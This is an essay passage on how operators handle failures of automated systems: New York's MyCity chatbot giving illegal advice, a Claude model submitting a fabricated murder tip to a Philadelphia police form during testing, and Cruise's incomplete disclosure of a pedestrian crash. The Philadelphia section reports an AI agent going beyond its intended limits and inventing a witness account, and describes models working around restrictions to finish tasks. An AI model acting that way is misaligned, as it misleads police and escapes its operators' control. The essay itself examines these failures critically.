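About five months later, reporters from The Markup and The City tested the chatbot. It advised landlords how to discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, as Vice recounts. Both practices are illegal in New York.

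The reporters asked the questions themselves, so their tests don't show how many owners acted on such advice. But users were unlikely to get these errors corrected. An employer who is told he may keep some of the tips has little reason to question the answer, and the waiter who loses the money doesn't see it.

The city kept the chatbot online and changed its warning. The page had said the bot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". According to The City (2024), the new version called it a "beta product" and told people to check every answer and not to use any as legal advice. The mayor, Eric Adams, said he had told his team to fix the problems, but days after the first report the bot was still encouraging illegal behaviour. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at NYU, called the decision to leave it online "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught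 telling businesses to break the law*).

The new warning was more candid than the old one, but it still applied equally to every answer. An owner who followed it and read the official page every time would be safe, but would be using the chatbot as little more than a search box.

City officials knew that a chatbot could damage public trust in them. The Markup (2024) quotes a recorded panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about bereavement refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal had ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800, including interest and fees, and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That customer knew who had misled him and had somewhere to complain. If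 a New York landlord relied on the city's chatbot and turned away a tenant, the tenant might have complained about the landlord but would have had no reason to suspect the chatbot.

Criticism continued despite the promised fixes. In December 2025 the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) criticised the whole MyCity programme, which had cost $100 million over more than four years and produced little. It also found that the chatbot gave inaccurate information and inconsistent responses.

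Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and announced that he would close the chatbot. TechRadar reports that he called it "functionally unusable" while discussing a $12 billion gap in the city's budget, and that Adams defended it. The Markup (2026) reported on 30 January that the city had no date yet for taking it down, while Vice describes it as discontinued. Either way, the chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after reporters first showed that it gave illegal advice.

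The decision to close the chatbot followed a change of mayor, a budget crisis and a critical audit. Any of these might have been enough, so it would be wrong to conclude that the loss of trust caused the closure. Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars, so closing it was also an easy saving to announce.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields blank, according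 to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Claude took this unintended action on a local institution's site after Anthropic set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. This was not a local deployment, and nobody in Philadelphia had asked Claude for anything. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

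Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police said that the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" was unacceptable. For 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, Anthropic did not know what its model had done. A daily check of every form its models submitted to real websites could have shortened the delay by more than two months, while a rule requiring it to report such incidents immediately could have shortened it by at most nine days.

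The police had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the tip among cases that had "minimal real-world impact". That describes the outcome fairly, but Anthropic can't take credit for it. If the tip had not been marked as spam, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

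Many false tips could do a lot of harm to a tip line, even though one does little. Imagine a site that receives 1,000 tips a year, of which 50 are useful. If AI agents add 1,000 false ones, the useful share falls from 5% to 2.5%, and police with limited time will probably read each tip less carefully. A real witness is then less likely to get a response and has less reason to risk writing.

Anthropic's decision to tell the police about a message in a spam folder is some evidence of honesty, because a company that cared only about its reputation could have kept quiet. The evidence is weaker than it would have been a year earlier. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had already disclosed more serious incidents in 2026, critics were calling for regulation, and hiding another incident would have been risky.

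Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It told each government agency affected and briefed the White House. Residents of Philadelphia learned which website was involved because their police department identified it. That seems a reasonable division of responsibility when the institution knows about the incident and is free to speak, but it gives local people no protection if the institution also prefers to keep quiet.

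Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, and said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. It described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise finish a task. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because the instructions didn't mention forms. Cutting off access is therefore the more convincing fix, since a model with no connection can't submit a form however it reads its instructions.

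Philadelphia can't easily check either change. If police see no more false tips, the fixes may have worked, or the tips may be going to spam as the first one did. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning of the tip. The police's public statement is the best evidence of local opinion, but it comes from one institution and doesn't show what residents thought.

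### Two robotaxi companies in San Francisco

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides in driverless cars, or robotaxis, throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected. General Motors owned Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. Both companies operated in the same streets under the same regulators, so comparing them is closer to a controlled comparison than most public cases allow.

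On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in the city centre and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise described the crash to journalists without mentioning the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on the afternoon of 3 October. Staff intended to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging to them. The firm found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators,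 but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide within days, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software that had made the car pull over. Its chief executive resigned. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

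Waymo stayed in San Francisco and expanded, but it also had failures. During a large power cut on 20 December 2025, its cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark and blocked other traffic. Waymo paused its service. Within days it explained that the cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays. It said it would change the software. The nurse-midwives behind the Rajasthan chatbot were similarly overloaded.

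After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the company said it had contacted the federal road-safety regulator the same day. It also said that the car had braked to under 6 miles per hour before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. The car's records can confirm its speed, but the comparison with a human driver depends on a model that Waymo chose, so it deserves more caution.

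Residents can see a robotaxi block a junction, but they need published data to learn the rate of serious injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving in San Francisco and three other cities up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

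Waymo employees wrote the study, but companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the count. The distance driven is too short to show much about deaths alone. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have had fewer than one over this distance.

Opinion in the city seems to have moved in Waymo's favour. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group that supports robotaxis, 44% of San Francisco voters supported them in 2023 and 67% did in 2025. People might have changed their minds because they rode in the cars, because they heard about the safety data or because Cruise had gone. They might also have got used to the cars, as owners of the robot rabbits may have.

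Waymo kept its permit, but this may not have been because it was more open, since it had no crash like the one in October, when a Cruise car dragged a person underneath it. The Department of Motor Vehicles had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August, after a collision with a fire engine. The department suspended Cruise's permits over both safety and honesty, and nobody can say whether a full account on 3 October would have prevented this.

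### Telling people in time

An operator can be late to disclose a failure, to detect it or to correct it, and each delay needs a different remedy. Cruise knew within hours that its car had dragged a pedestrian but failed to tell officials plainly. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip, then told the police nine days later. New York learned from the press that its chatbot was giving illegal advice, and it told users to be careful but left the errors in place.

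A clinic whose chatbot gives wrong doses could fail in any of these ways. It has to sample the bot's answers to find errors early. To report them honestly, it has to state the worst fact first and in words, because an operator can offer the evidence and still leave people uninformed, as Cruise did with its video. A useful notice would list which answers were wrong, the dates the bot gave them, and what users should do if they acted on one, since "We have improved our service" would not help someone who had already given a child the wrong dose.

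Early notice also helps people who don't trust the operator. If the clinic reports the error the day it's found, a nurse can still check the children who received the drug, whatever she thinks of the clinic's motives. This is a better argument for prompt disclosure than its effect on the operator's reputation, which these cases can't establish. The experiments on apology and deception make it plausible that concealment does lasting damage, but their participants lost only small sums to strangers, so the results may not apply to failures like these.

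### Someone to call and something to offer

Someone must be able to reach the operator during a failure, because confused drivers at a dark junction can't negotiate with an empty car. California responded to such problems with a law, passed in 2024 and in force from July 2026, that requires robotaxi companies to keep a phone line open for emergency officials and to fit their cars with a device that lets officials speak to remote staff.

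The Philadelphia police had nobody to call because the false tip gave no name. If Anthropic had made its test models identify themselves in every form they filled in, the police could have complained on 19 July. They might still have missed a message in the spam folder, but other sites might not have. For a village chatbot, the equivalent is a named person with a phone number and the authority to correct an answer. A general enquiries address at a company abroad would be much less useful.

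Compensation matters most to people who have already suffered harm, and the operator may not know who they are. Cruise knew whom its car had injured, but New York would have had to find business owners who had asked about tips, then their workers. A small local operator can often find the people affected more easily, because it knows its users and may have records of their conversations. The charity in Rajasthan could have phoned all 20 of its health workers in an afternoon, and they could have visited the patients. This advantage depends, though, on keeping records that some users would rather the operator didn't have.

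Compensation doesn't make the next failure less likely, as the condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan showed. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed a shop cat that was well known to its neighbours in San Francisco's Mission District. The company expressed sympathy and promised to donate to an animal organisation. Neighbours could reasonably accept the gesture and still ask whether the cars had become better at detecting an animal underneath them.

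### The power to switch a system off

In New York, the body that launched the chatbot and promoted it as a first also had the power to switch it off. The Markup quotes a partner at Nuvalence, a company that worked on the tool, who said that in every conversation with the commissioner's team the question was "How do we get to yes?" People who have worked that way for months are badly placed to decide to shut the tool down. The chatbot lost its political support only after a new mayor, who had not launched it, took office.

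Cruise's regulators were separate from the company and suspended its permits 22 days after the crash. The city could not have suspended them, because the state licenses robotaxis. After the cat's death, a San Francisco supervisor called for letting each county's voters decide whether to allow robotaxis. Local control would give residents more say, but anger over one memorable accident might then end a service that injures fewer people than human drivers do. Independent crash data would help voters weigh such an accident against the service's overall safety record.

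Switching off a whole system also harms the people who rely on it. A health worker with no other source of advice at night could lose hundreds of good answers because the bot gave bad ones about a single drug. Operators can reduce this harm by blocking only the subjects the system gets wrong. New York could have stopped its chatbot from answering questions about tips and housing vouchers on the day the reports appeared, and sent people to the official pages instead. The city would still have needed someone to test the other subjects for unreported errors.

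A clinic can settle most of this before launch. It can authorize someone outside the project, such as a senior nurse, to block a subject or stop the bot without asking permission. It can also agree on what would justify each step. One confirmed wrong dose might justify blocking questions about that drug, while three dangerous errors in a month might justify stopping the bot until someone has reviewed it. The clinic also needs to rehearse the shutdown, because the nurse may have to do it when the engineer can't be reached.
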